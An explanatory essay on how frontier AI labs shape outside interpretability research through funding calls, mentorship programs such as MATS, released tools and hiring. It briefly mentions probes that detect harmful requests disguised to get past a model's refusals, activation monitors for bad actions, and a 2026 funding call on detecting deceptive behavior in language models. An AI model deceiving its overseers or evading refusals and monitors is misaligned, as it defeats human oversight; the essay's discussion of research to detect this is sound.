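# How frontier AI labs shape outside interpretability research through funding and mentorship

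## The channels, and how to tell steering from agreement

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside AI models. The frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models (chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind), have their own interpretability teams, but outside researchers do much of the work. Many of them have a mentor at a lab, receive funding from a lab or its employees, or later work for a lab.

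Subhash Kantamneni and Joshua Engels, two MIT students, wrote *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) in the MATS mentorship program. Their mentor was Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, and their main experiments used tools Google DeepMind had released. Engels has since become a research scientist at Google DeepMind, according to MATS's profile *Joshua Engels (Josh)*. Did the lab change what the two students studied, or would they have studied it anyway?

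### What interpretability researchers do

A language model's rules come from training rather than being written by hand. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called parameters, until the model predicts text well. When the model then processes a prompt, each of its layers produces more numbers, called activations. Anyone with a copy of the model can read all of these numbers, but, as Nanda told 80,000 Hours, a careers organization with a podcast, we do not know what any of them mean. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a model's behavior by the computations inside it.

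A probe, the simplest of the common tools, is a small classifier that detects one property from a model's activations. To build one, researchers collect prompts with and without the property, record the activations for both groups, and fit a standard statistical formula that separates them. Nanda's team did this for harmful requests that users had disguised to get past a model's refusals. The model often complied, but a probe could still detect from its activations that the request was harmful.

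Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't require the researcher to decide in advance what to look for. It is a small network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a few active "features" out of a very large set. Researchers then work out what each feature stands for from the texts that activate it. In one SAE for Google's Gemma 2 model, Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature for mentions of living rooms and another for objects related to scientific experiments.

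To test whether such features help with a practical job, they gathered 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as telling whether a headline ran on the front page. For each task they trained some probes on the raw activations and others on SAE features. They then simulated a practitioner who picks whichever probe does best on validation data. With plenty of balanced data, this practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. There was no average gain with scarce or unbalanced data either, though the team had expected SAEs to help most there. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, Kantamneni and Engels called these results "substantially more negative" than the ones they had posted a few months earlier.

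An attribution graph is a diagram of which internal features contributed to a particular output, and by how much. Suppose someone asks Anthropic's model Claude what to call a person who studies the stars, and it answers "An astronomer". In this example, from a LessWrong discussion of Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Claude computes "astronomer" before it writes the article, and that determines the choice of "An" over "A". A graph of the answer would show this as a link from an "astronomer" feature to the word "An". Anthropic draws such graphs by replacing parts of the model with transcoders, according to Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*. Transcoders are relatives of SAEs that imitate a layer's computation using sparse features.

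### Five channels

A channel is a way that money, mentorship, tools or jobs reach outside researchers. Five channels matter for interpretability, and they differ most in who chooses the research question.

| Channel | Who pays | Who picks the people | Who picks the question | What the researcher receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropic calls for proposals | Foundations and donor funds, some with ties to labs | The funder's staff and reviewers | The applicant, within topics the funder names | Money for salaries and computing |
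| Mentorship programs | The program, largely out of donations | The mentor, often a lab employee | Mentor and fellow, within the mentor's agenda | Stipend, computing, housing, a mentor's time |
| Developer grants | A lab, alone or with other companies | The lab, or reviewers it appoints | The applicant, within the lab's themes | Money, or in-kind support such as computing credits and model access |
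| Lab-run fellowships | The lab | The lab | Lab mentors propose; fellows choose and shape | Stipend, computing money, a mentor, sometimes a job |
| Donations from lab employees | Employees, out of their own wealth | The donor, or a fund manager | Usually the recipient | Money |

Someone in a lab-run fellowship still barely counts as an outside researcher. Anthropic told applicants to its first cohort that they would work full-time with its staff but would not officially be employees.

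Many projects draw on several channels at once. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which presents a software library for training transcoders and drawing attribution graphs, thanks the German and Canadian governments and three philanthropic funders, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until late 2025). *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2025) works with a method that came from Anthropic. Open Philanthropy funded Paulo's part, and Emmanuel Ameisen of Anthropic gave feedback on the early experiments. If outside support did change either project, it is hard to say which supporter was responsible.

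### Four levers

Any channel can act on research by selecting people, proposing questions, supplying tools and computing, or offering jobs.

Through selection, a lab can end up with mentees who share its views without changing anyone's mind. In his 2025 call for MATS applicants, *Neel Nanda MATS applications open due Aug 29*, Nanda asked applicants to spend 12 to 20 hours on an interpretability problem of their choice and send him a write-up. He was open to anything that showed research skill, but wrote that he "will be more excited about those matching my research interests". MATS's *Neel Nanda* page describes his approach as pragmatic interpretability, Google DeepMind's name for work that aims at measurable progress on present safety problems without waiting for a full understanding of the model. A student who thinks this approach is a mistake will probably apply elsewhere.

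The same call came with a long list of suggested problems. Mentors in Anthropic's fellowship propose work more directly. They "pitch" projects, which fellows choose among and shape, on questions that Anthropic says align with its overall research priorities. Lab researchers also help write agendas for the wider field. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists unsolved problems on behalf of Schmidt Sciences, and its authors include employees of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, along with people from universities and nonprofits.

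Tools also reach researchers who have never met a mentor. Training good SAEs for a large model takes a lot of computing. Google DeepMind's release of a ready-made set, Gemma Scope, greatly reduced the computing needed for SAE experiments, but only for those on Google's Gemma models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library for drawing attribution graphs on popular open models. Two Anthropic fellows, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, built the library, and its Gemma graphs used transcoders from the Gemma Scope project. Software alone is not always enough, and *The Residual Stream*, the newsletter of Neuronpedia, which hosts the graphs online, credits Anthropic with spending "significant time" helping other organizations implement the method properly.

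The prospect of a job can influence people long before any offer, because a student who hopes to join a lab has a reason to pick topics its staff care about, even if nobody there asks for it. The labs are open about this prospect. Anthropic lists interest in a full-time role at the company among the signs of a good fit for its fellowship, and one applicant, known online as aarnphm, posted answers to a form with a question about how likely the applicant was to accept such an offer. In his call, Nanda mentioned seven alumni who now do interpretability research at frontier labs. Such hiring figures show that the prospect is real, but not that anyone chose a topic because of it, since a lab would also want to hire people who had shared its interests all along. Hiring does extend the chain of mentorship. According to MATS's *Joshua Engels* page, he now has a stream of his own, meaning a mentor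 with a stated agenda and the fellows that mentor picks.

### Steering as a counterfactual

Steering is a change in what outside researchers study, or how they study it, that would not have happened without the channel. Let Y₁ be the topic a researcher works on when a channel reaches them, and Y₀ the topic they would have worked on otherwise. The channel has steered the researcher if Y₁ and Y₀ differ. If they are the same and the lab also favors that topic, that is agreement. Steering is hard to tell from agreement because we can observe only one of Y₁ and Y₀ for any researcher.

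Engels had already published work that used SAEs to study how models represent information, and Nanda names him as a scholar who had written several great interpretability papers before he arrived. This suggests that his Y₀, what he would have done without MATS, was probably more work on SAEs. The narrower choice to test SAEs against strong simple baselines on a practical task may have been his, Kantamneni's or Nanda's; the paper does not state who proposed it. The mentorship may therefore have steered his method, though it probably did not steer his choice of subject.

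Nanda says that five of his eight scholars in one 2025 cohort were newcomers with minimal experience of mechanistic interpretability, and without the program some of them might never have entered the field. Compared with no program, then, the program changed their topic almost by definition. It is more informative to compare it with a program offering the same stipend and equally good mentoring from someone with no stake in a lab's agenda. Much of the disagreement about lab influence comes from people using different baselines. Defenders of these programs tend to count the researchers who would otherwise be doing something else, while critics ask what those researchers would have done with funding less tied to a lab's agenda.

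Funding can also steer a field without changing any researcher's choice of method, an effect that studying individuals will miss. If a funder supports only people who already use method A, Y₁ equals Y₀ for each of them, but users of A publish more, stay in the field longer and train more students, so the field moves toward A. Philosophers of science call this industrial selection when the sponsor is a company. It counts as steering the field because the mix of work would have been different without the money.

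The best available stand-in for Y₀ is usually a similar person who narrowly missed out on the channel's funding or mentorship. Nanda's program looks well suited to this comparison because he admits about 32 people to a trial phase and takes about eight of them further. But the program also affects people he turns down. In the same cohort, five of them found other MATS mentors, and Nanda helped eight to ten write papers on their trial projects. If the two groups later worked on similar things, the program may have had little effect, or it may have affected both.

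### Four rival explanations

Outsiders may work on what labs work on for reasons that have nothing to do with steering.

One explanation is that everybody has read the same evidence. In 2025 Smith, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind, reported that SAEs did worse than plain probes at detecting harmful prompts, and a researcher with no link to any lab could reasonably have dropped SAEs after reading that. If shared evidence is the explanation, unconnected researchers should change direction about as fast and as far as connected ones, and only after the results come out. Not all the results are independent, though. Smith and colleagues cited the MATS paper in support of one of their points, but Nanda and Rajamanoharan co-wrote both papers. Labs also use each other's evidence. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, drew on experiments at Anthropic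 to justify his team's change of direction.

Labs sometimes interpret the same evidence differently, which helps distinguish steering from agreement. In the LessWrong discussion of Anthropic's attribution graphs, one commenter wrote, "DeepMind says boo SAEs, now Anthropic says yay SAEs!" If people mentored at both labs then moved in the same direction, shared evidence would be a good explanation. If each group kept to its host's favorite method, the cause would have to be either steering or the selection of like-minded people. A fellows' project on a new kind of SAE, which appeared on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread in June 2026, fits the second pattern, but one project is very weak evidence.

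Shared goals are harder to separate from steering, because people who worry about the same risks will find the same problems important. An interest that came before the tie to the lab and outlasts it suggests shared goals. For example, Hanna was one of the fellows who built Anthropic's circuit-tracing library. His research proposal *Google PhD Fellowship* described a doctorate spent on circuits, the sets of model components behind a given behavior, including work on a circuit-finding library and a benchmark. Anthropic seems to have found someone already doing this kind of work and given him a larger version of it.

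The appeal of free tools is hard to separate from steering, since labs can also steer research by releasing tools. Researchers who adopt a method because the software is free would have done the same if a university had released it. If that is why they adopt it, we would expect use to jump soon after a release, among people with and without ties to the lab, and mostly on the models the tool supports. Whether to call this steering depends on whether someone else would have supplied an equivalent. University researchers in China did so for SAEs with Llama Scope, which Kantamneni and colleagues used to repeat their core experiments on Meta's Llama model. *CLT-Forge* is a similar case for attribution graphs, though it came almost a year after Anthropic's library.

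The influence can also run the other way, with labs copying outsiders. In that case, the outside work should come first, and the lab's papers should cite it and build on it. Transcoders appear to fit this pattern, although an employee of another lab supervised the outside researchers. In 2024, Jacob Dunefsky and Philippe Chlenski, who were MATS fellows, explored transcoders as a way of tracing circuits with their supervisor, Nanda, who was already at Google DeepMind. In 2025, Anthropic built its attribution graphs on a version that spans several layers.

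### Independence and diversity

Independence is a researcher's freedom to choose questions and to publish results that a sponsor would not welcome. Diversity is how widely the field as a whole spreads across different approaches.

A field can have independent researchers without having a variety of approaches, and vice versa. If a hundred professors with secure jobs and no sponsors all downloaded the same free library because it saved them a year of engineering, they would be independent, but their work would be nearly uniform. If four labs each dictated every detail of their fellows' projects but disagreed with one another about method, the field would try four approaches even though none of the fellows were free to choose their own.

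The MATS paper on SAEs is some evidence of independence. Two students used tools from the lab that employed their mentor and reported that a technique did not help, and two researchers from that lab co-authored the paper. But this is a fairly easy test of independence, since the result did not go against Nanda's views. By MATS's account, he had been growing more pessimistic about ambitious interpretability since mid-2024. A mentee's paper showing that pragmatic interpretability had failed would be a harder test.

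In the same paper, Kantamneni and colleagues say they knew of only two earlier papers in which SAEs had failed to help with a practical task, despite the large literature on SAEs. Perhaps researchers had found other failures and kept them quiet out of regard for mentors, funders or future employers. That would be a lack of independence, and rules protecting the right to publish could help. Or perhaps nearly everyone was busy improving SAEs and few had compared them with something simpler. Publication rules wouldn't fix that, but a funder willing to pay for unfashionable comparisons might.

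## Philanthropic calls for proposals, from 2021 to 2026

In a request for proposals (RFP), a funder publicly lists the topics it wants to fund. Applicants design their own projects, so the funder influences the research mostly through its list of topics and the conditions attached to each. In 2021 Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research now called Coefficient Giving, had Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, write the interpretability part of its list.

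### Olah's program in the 2021 call

Before Anthropic, Olah led Circuits, an attempt to explain image-recognition networks a few neurons at a time, published as a series of articles in the online journal Distill. Nick Beckstead and Asya Bergal, who ran the 2021 call, named Olah as the author of his text but posted it on the Alignment Forum themselves so that he would not feel obliged to answer comments.

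Interpretability was one of four research directions in Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment*, alongside measuring risks, improving human feedback, and making AI truthful. Anyone, including people in industry, could apply for up to $1 million over two years. Every applicant, even one who did not share the funder's worries, had to explain how the project would help avoid certain failures of advanced AI, and the staff promised to examine these answers critically. Open Philanthropy required a three-page progress report every six months and a final report, which left it little say in how a project developed.

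Olah (2021) wanted research toward "reverse engineering" trained networks, which means translating their parameters into algorithms that people can understand. Developers can only test for safety problems they have thought of. Programmers catch unexpected faults in ordinary software by reading the code, but nobody can read a neural network that way. With a translation, auditors might find problems nobody had thought to test for. As early evidence, Olah cited an analysis of CLIP, a model that links images with text. The analysis found neurons related to religion, pregnancy, mental health and other sensitive traits, whereas most research on bias dealt with only a few categories such as race and gender.

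The intermediate goal was to understand one modern network completely. Researchers had come closest with InceptionV1, an image classifier, by reverse engineering about 30% of its neurons. Olah called the intermediate goal "aspirational", and achieving it would still fall far short of the ultimate goal, a general method for understanding networks of any size.

Olah's suggested topics closely followed Circuits. One was to find more features, the things neurons respond to, and more of the circuits connecting them, with three Circuits articles as examples. Another was to make the approach work on larger networks. The largest circuit anyone had reverse engineered, which detects curves in images, has about 50,000 parameters, and language models are many orders of magnitude larger. He hoped for shortcuts like one that worked in the early layers of image networks, where many neurons are rotated or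 resized versions of one another. Treating these neurons as a family had made some circuits up to 50 times simpler.

The remaining topic was polysemanticity, where one neuron responds to several unrelated things. If an auditor finds that a "female" neuron excites a "nurse" neuron and inhibits a "doctor" neuron, that looks like bias. If a "wheel/female/tree" neuron excites a "car/nurse/waterfall" neuron, it is much less clear what to conclude. Olah mentioned the theory that networks store more features than they have neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons. Researchers later developed SAEs largely to separate those features again.

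Olah expected most suitable projects to be "in a similar vein to Circuits". He welcomed other ideas, but projects had to map a network's parameters to understandable algorithms. A proposal about probes alone would have been a poor fit, because a probe detects a property without explaining how the model computes it.

### Christiano's comments

Paul Christiano, who had recently left OpenAI and founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, responded in *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP*. He agreed with nearly all of the RFP and differed mainly on scale. Open Philanthropy had called proposals on scaling to larger models "of particular interest", but Christiano thought people should mostly not worry about this yet. He argued that researchers hardly ever understood even a small piece of a network well, and he saw this as the bottleneck. If they learned to do so, he thought, they could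 probably automate the steps a person takes, efficiently enough for the largest models.

Christiano also proposed that success should mean understanding a piece of a network well enough to replace it without making the network worse. Circuits had tried this with curve detectors. Switching them off lowered the network's accuracy by 3.3%, and a hand-written replacement recovered half of the loss. He considered this the most exciting part of the series, but cautioned that the sample was small, that curves might be an unusually easy case, and that recovering all of the loss would be far more informative than recovering half. He suggested "finishing the job" on curve detectors as a first project for newcomers to applied alignment work. He also doubted that polysemanticity was something to avoid, since a neuron in a powerful system might not have a single meaning, just as a transistor in a computer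 doesn't.

Christiano did not work at Anthropic but wanted much the same research, which is some evidence that Olah's program had support on its merits. This evidence is not independent, since Christiano called himself "not at all an expert" in the area and gave Olah much of the credit for championing the approach when Christiano himself was less optimistic about it.

### Who received the 2021 money

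An early version of Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* put the total at $14,459,002. Good Ventures' page of the same title, which notes an update in May 2025, puts it at $16,604,737. Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, pays for most of the grants that Open Philanthropy recommends. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. Both totals cover all four directions. Six of the 24 recipients on the later list worked on interpretability, so if their grants were of average size, they received about $4 million in total.

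Those six are David Bau of Northeastern University, Eugene Belilovsky of Concordia University, Ruth Fong of Princeton, Surya Ganguli of Stanford, Roger Grosse of the University of Toronto and Yonatan Belinkov of the Technion in Israel. The early list has Monte MacDiarmid and Kevin Wang in place of Ganguli and Belinkov. Across all directions, the later list drops four people who had no institution beside their names and adds four at universities. Neither version includes a reason for the changes. They left almost only academics on the published list, although the call was open to independent researchers and companies.

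The lists give names and institutions but no project titles, so they don't show whether these academics took up Olah's program. Belinkov's case suggests that applicants did not have to become Circuits researchers. Four years later, Open Philanthropy pointed to his work as a general reference on probes, which belong to a different tradition from reverse engineering. Bau received a further $562,128 over two years, which Open Philanthropy described as support for interpreting large language models. That fits Olah's wish to see interpretability move to larger models, but almost any interpretability research of the period would fit it too.

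Professors with their own laboratories and reputations are also among the people least likely to change topic for a grant of under $1 million. A more plausible effect is industrial selection, with a philanthropist as the sponsor. The money may have let professors whose work already fitted the call train more students in that work. Someone could check this by comparing the six laboratories' papers from before and after Open Philanthropy made the awards in April 2022, and then following their students.

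### The 2025 call

The next big call, Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025), was larger and more detailed. Open Philanthropy expected to spend about $40 million over five months, with grants typically ranging from $50,000 to $5 million. Applicants began with a 300-word expression of interest. Instead of one section on interpretability, the call had 21 research areas in five clusters, each area with its own criteria and suggested projects. Open Philanthropy starred its eight favorite areas. It marked three others with a dagger to show that it would set a high bar for them, and encouraged applicants with more than one idea to avoid these.

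Seven areas made up a cluster on "model transparency". Two more, in a cluster called "trust from first principles", also relate to how models work internally.

| Area | Marking | What Open Philanthropy wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Applications of white-box techniques | Star | Practical uses of a model's internals, compared with the best methods that ignore them |
| Activation monitoring | None | Tests of probes as detectors of bad actions while a model runs |
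| Finding feature representations | None | Ways of finding features that address a known weakness of SAEs |
| Toy models for interpretability | None | Small networks that explain a puzzle about large ones, or that researchers can reverse engineer |
| Externalizing reasoning | None | Small models that do most of their reasoning in readable text |
| Interpretability benchmarks | None | Standard tasks for comparing interpretability methods |
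| More transparent architectures | Dagger | New kinds of models that are easier to understand from the start |
| White-box estimation of rare misbehavior | Star | Estimates of how likely an output is when it is too rare to find by sampling |
| Theoretical study of inductive biases | None | Theories of what kinds of solutions training tends to produce |

Only one of the seven transparency areas had a star, compared with four of the five areas on attacking and defending models. *TAIS RFP* (2025), Open Philanthropy's detailed guide to the areas, qualified the star for estimating rare misbehavior, describing the area as a favorite "for researchers with strong theoretical backgrounds".

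Olah had wanted steps toward completely understanding a modern network. By 2025, the starred area rested on the idea that "partial understanding can still aid in reducing risk", and the goal of reverse engineering a whole network remained mainly in the area on toy models. Olah had also been willing to consider networks designed to be interpretable, provided they performed as well as ordinary ones and were as easy to train. Open Philanthropy dropped that condition and asked only for a small working language model, but it marked the topic with a dagger and wrote that the approach had historically had "an intellectual appeal out of proportion to its tractability".

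### Conditions against crowding, and conditions that suit the labs

Some of the conditions encouraged a wider range of research. Open Philanthropy described its interest in finding features as "diversifying beyond sparse autoencoders" (SAEs), then the most widely studied approach. Applicants in this area had to say which blind spot or limitation of sparse dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes SAEs, they meant to address. The guide also discouraged "hill-climbing", or making small changes to an existing technique to score slightly better on an established measure. Thoughtful modifications of SAEs could still qualify, but well-motivated proposals that departed further from existing techniques had a better chance. Open Philanthropy said it wanted to avoid "an overfocus on a small fraction of the research landscape".

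Open Philanthropy also wanted researchers to fully reverse engineer a wider range of small networks. So many researchers had followed up on the one that Nanda and colleagues reverse engineered that the field risked drawing general conclusions from a single example. For benchmarks, Open Philanthropy preferred test networks with a realistic internal structure, so that a good score would not just confirm the assumptions behind popular methods. Applicants who wanted to move a model's reasoning into readable text had to go beyond what companies already had a commercial reason to do.

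Other conditions favored work that a developer could use. A probe that catches bad actions as a model runs is most useful to someone who runs models for the public, and the guide referred readers to an Anthropic post on why this mattered. As far as Open Philanthropy knew, probes had not yet proved useful for realistic oversight. Applicants had to compare them with strong alternatives. Those with plenty of labeled examples should also train the model itself as a classifier on those examples, while those with few might compare the probe with a model instructed to look for the problem.

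The starred area on practical applications similarly required comparing the best method that uses a model's internals with the best one that doesn't. As an example, the guide cited work at Anthropic by Durmus and colleagues, who tried to reduce bias by adjusting SAE features and found that this worked no better than careful prompting. Such requirements suit developers, who want to know what works, but they are also ordinary good practice, and they can reveal the weaknesses of a lab's favorite method as easily as those of anyone else's. They encourage comparisons like the one in the MATS paper that found little benefit from SAE probes.

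The push for diversity was limited because the funder still used the labs' methods as the reference point for work meant to depart from them. Applicants with a quite different idea of what a feature is had to present it as an answer to a weakness of SAEs. The guide cited five attempts to improve on the basic SAE, three of them from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

Open Philanthropy also favored some ideas from outside the labs. The guide suggested decomposing a model's weights directly instead of studying its activations, an idea it credited to Chughtai and Bushnaq, both then associated with Apollo Research, an AI safety organization. Jake Mendel, a program officer on the funder's technical safety team, used to be a research scientist at Apollo, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, and the guide also cites his research. The area on rare misbehavior grew out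 of a paper by Wu and Hilton of Christiano's Alignment Research Center. In that paper, a method that ignores the model's internals did better than one that extrapolates from its activations. Open Philanthropy was still more excited about improving the activation-based method, because it might work for behavior too rare for the other method to find.

None of this is necessarily improper, since staff who know a field will have worked somewhere in it. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that the areas were "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with" and said they were not meant as an objective ranking.

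### Advisors, critics and grants

Open Philanthropy drew up the 2025 list "in consultation with our technical advisors", but did not name them in the call. The 2021 call was more open, since readers of Olah's text knew he had written it. Lab researchers' ideas did reach the 2025 guide, which referred applicants in two of its starred areas to projects that Joe Benton of Anthropic had proposed. Anthropic's alignment researchers also published a list, *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, of topics that outsiders could study and AI developers would find useful. A funder may consult such lists because it wants its grantees' results to reach the people who train the models, rather than because it is taking instructions.

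When the funder posted its guide on the Alignment Forum (Open Philanthropy, 2025), one commenter was sad to see so little about alignment itself, meaning how to build a system that does what its developer intends. The commenter had worked on MONA, a Google DeepMind training method, and listed it among the topics that deserved more attention. The commenter conceded that much of this work was "much better suited to frontier labs", but argued that academia and nonprofits should try anyway because they were so much bigger than the labs. Another participant, whom the first calls Fabien, doubted that this would help. Fabien argued that labs would adopt such techniques without outside help if they made models more useful, and that otherwise the safety case was probably too weak to persuade them.

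The exchange shows why it is hard to separate a lab researcher's knowledge from their interests. The first commenter knew from experience what it takes to train a model with MONA, which few outsiders could have known, but that experience also gave them a stake in the method. Fabien's objection also applies to interpretability, because philanthropic money does the most good on questions that labs would otherwise neglect, and a list of what labs find useful is a poor guide to those questions.

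There seems to be no public list of recipients for the $40 million call like the one for 2021, so it is harder to tell what the money funded. Good Ventures does link the call to a $1.1 million award to Redwood Research, a nonprofit, for collaborations with external researchers on related projects. At least some of the money therefore went through an intermediary that helped shape the projects. MATS puts the technical safety team's total grants for 2025 at more than $150 million, several times the call's planned budget.

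Funders also support interpretability without public competitions. In September 2024 Open Philanthropy recommended $737,000 over two years for a group under Atticus Geiger, according to Good Ventures' *Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group — Interpretability Work*. The grant was for research, as well as course materials and a mentorship program to teach newcomers the group's approach. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, distributes a further $12 million from Open Philanthropy. It considers only researchers nominated by experts with a strong track record because it lacks the staff to evaluate applications, according to its page *Grantmaking*. One FAR.AI grant funds work to explain how superhuman chess and Go systems reach their decisions.

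According to Giving What We Can's *AI interpretability research at Harvard University*, Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors, recommended funding for Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas at Harvard after asking other researchers about their work. Nomination and private consultation favor people whom established researchers already know. A public call has the advantage that strangers can apply and anyone can read the criteria and object to them.

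### Schmidt Sciences: from a broad review to a narrow call

In 2025, Apollo Research compiled the review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* to advise Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of Wendy and Eric Schmidt. Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, also helped pay for OpenAI's grants. Lab employees and outside researchers wrote the review, which covers the weaknesses of current methods, how to apply those methods to particular goals, and the social questions around the work. It presents its open problems as ones the field might benefit from prioritizing, which makes it useful to a funder choosing what to support.

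Because there are so many authors, one person's method is unlikely to define the field the way Circuits did in 2021. But a synthesis also hides disagreement, so a reader can't easily tell which problems the lab employees put forward or which ones the academics would have left out.

In 2026, Schmidt Sciences opened an interpretability call that was far narrower than the review. The pilot program offered $300,000 to $1 million for one- to three-year projects on a single subject, deceptive behavior in language models. The funder defined this as a contradiction between a model's outputs or actions and what it internally represents as true or best. Applicants could work on detecting this behavior, changing the model to reduce it, or applying the results. Successful tools had to outperform methods that need no access to the model's weights.

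*Open Problems* expressed the hope that interpretability would shed light on the nature of intelligence, among other things. The pilot excluded research on AI for science, general-purpose auditing or how models generalize unless it also measured an effect on monitoring, steering or assessing deception. It also excluded work on improving the training objective of SAEs that didn't test whether monitoring or steering improved. Schmidt Sciences did welcome negative results showing that ordinary fine-tuning consistently beats interpretability methods at changing a model's behavior, which gives applicants some protection if their method fails.

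These rules resemble Google DeepMind's pragmatic interpretability, but the resemblance alone is weak evidence of the lab's influence, because Open Philanthropy had asked for strong baselines a year earlier and the disappointing results on SAEs were public. The definition of deception does favor certain methods, because it assumes that a model represents its beliefs internally. Probes for dishonesty are meant to detect those beliefs, and Schmidt Sciences called probing the best current way of detecting such behavior. A researcher who doubts that models have such beliefs would struggle to write a fitting proposal.

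The pilot listed universities, national laboratories and nonprofit research organizations around the world as eligible applicants, but not companies. The call also reached people beyond the readers of AI safety forums when UC Santa Cruz's *Open call* (2026) forwarded it to the university's science faculty and researchers. Winners could ask for computing, help from software engineers, and credits for using frontier labs' models. Staff and external reviewers were to judge the proposals, and signs of progress might lead to a much larger investment. The prospect of that investment gives people a reason to move toward deception research even if they don't win a pilot grant.

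### Other calls in 2026, and public money

Coefficient Giving's own calls in 2026 covered other subjects. Its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance was open until January, and another *Request for Proposals*, on AI for forecasting and sound reasoning, closed on February 7. Less than three weeks after the second call closed, Coefficient Giving announced that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund and expected to support fewer of the projects than planned, which left applicants who had changed their plans to suit the call at greater risk of going unfunded. A third call offered $10 million to $30 million for work on health and wellbeing as AI advances, with particular attention to poorer countries, according to Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026).

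None of the three calls was about interpretability, but the technical team kept making grants and was recruiting people to help write future calls. The funder now has a stream in MATS, where fellows work as junior grantmakers. According to MATS, they may write a section of a future RFP with guidance from a mentor, which usually takes a long literature review and conversations with many outside experts. A future interpretability section may therefore come from an early-career fellow who has gathered the opinions of many leading researchers, whereas the 2021 section came from the best-known researcher in the field.

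Schmidt Sciences ran a broader program in the same year. Its *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)* had one tier of grants up to $1 million and another from $1 million to more than $5 million. Schmidt Sciences also shared a call with a lab, so applicants to that call couldn't choose the philanthropist's money over the lab's. Google DeepMind, Google's charity Google.org, the British government's research agency ARIA and the Cooperative AI Foundation joined Schmidt Sciences in offering up to $1 million per project for research on the risks of many interacting AI agents, according to University at Albany's *Schmidt Sciences and Others*.

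Public programs are now of a similar size, and some also involve the labs. Britain's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with more than £15 million. It later announced the first 60 grants, for alignment research of all kinds, and an increase in total support to £27 million. That total is more than Open Philanthropy spent on its 2021 call. The backers include Anthropic, Schmidt Sciences, Amazon's cloud business and Canadian public bodies. With this many backers, no single one can easily dictate the program, but researchers who want funding with no connection to a frontier lab would have to look elsewhere.

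### Should experts with a stake write the call?

The best argument for asking someone like Olah to write a call for proposals is that a funder without expertise can't tell a good proposal from a bad one. In 2025, Open Philanthropy discouraged applications on all three of its dagger topics because it feared it might "lack the expertise to distinguish useful proposals from off-target proposals". A knowledgeable author can make a funder bolder, and in 2021 few people knew as much as Olah about reverse engineering networks. His text described which results existed, how small they were and why they might not scale, which applicants would have struggled to learn from a general invitation to study interpretability.

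Olah had a conflict of interest because his expertise came from Circuits. He measured progress by how much of a network researchers had explained in Circuits' terms, and most of the projects he suggested would extend or repair that approach. His company also stood to gain from published results it could build on and from students with skills it needed. He could have been entirely sincere, since people who have spent years on a method usually believe in it, but the effect would be the same.

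Still, writing a topic gives someone less influence than choosing the grantees. Open Philanthropy has published no evidence that Olah chose them, and Belinkov's inclusion suggests that whoever did took a fairly broad view. The 2025 call also shows that having the funder's staff write the topics instead of a lab author does not remove the problem. The staff had preferences from their own research careers, and the advisors were unnamed, so readers cannot tell where they worked. Readers in 2021 could at least compare Olah's suggestions with his publications.

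A funder that wants both expertise and variety could ask two named experts who disagree to write rival sections of its call, for example one on reverse engineering and one on probes, and give neither expert a role in selecting proposals. It could also learn how the text steers applicants by showing one section to a random half of the people it invites to apply and the other to the rest. Any consistent difference between the two sets of proposals would be due to the text. The comparison would not show which proposals people had merely reworded to fit, but the funder could find that out by reading the winners' papers two years later.

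## Lab researchers as mentors in outside programs, from 2022

MATS is a nonprofit program that brings early-career researchers to Berkeley or London for about three months to work on AI safety with an experienced mentor. MATS reports 631 alumni. Many of the mentors work at frontier labs, and the program lets them supervise small teams of people their labs neither employ nor pay.

### Who pays for MATS

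MATS's *Financial Transparency* lists about $20.9 million in cash donations for 2025. About 96% of it came from Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures, the funders behind the 2021 and 2025 calls for proposals. In 2024 they gave about 65% of the $6.2 million total, mostly through a single grant of $3,382,029 listed in Open Philanthropy's *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0*.

Frontier labs gave MATS only in-kind support. Anthropic donated credits worth about $35,000 in 2024, Google $100,000 in 2025 and OpenAI $120,000 in 2026. Together, the gifts equal about 1% of the cash MATS received in 2025, so it could easily do without them.

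MATS would find lab employees' time hard to replace, because money doesn't easily buy it. When MATS surveyed its mentors in winter 2023–24, 95% said that taking on one more fellow would slow down their own projects. MATS's organizers also wrote that their funding depends partly on how enthusiastic funders are about the mentors in a given cohort.

### How MATS chooses mentors

Until early 2024, MATS's executives chose the mentors themselves. They wanted a "diverse portfolio of research bets" that might help even if some research agendas failed. They asked how much an agenda would reduce catastrophic risk, what trusted experts thought of it, whether it could open up a new paradigm, and what the mentor would do without MATS's support. MATS then had about 60 fellows in a field of about 500 technical researchers, and the organizers warned that backing too many mentors of one kind "might unintentionally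 steer the composition of the AI safety research field".

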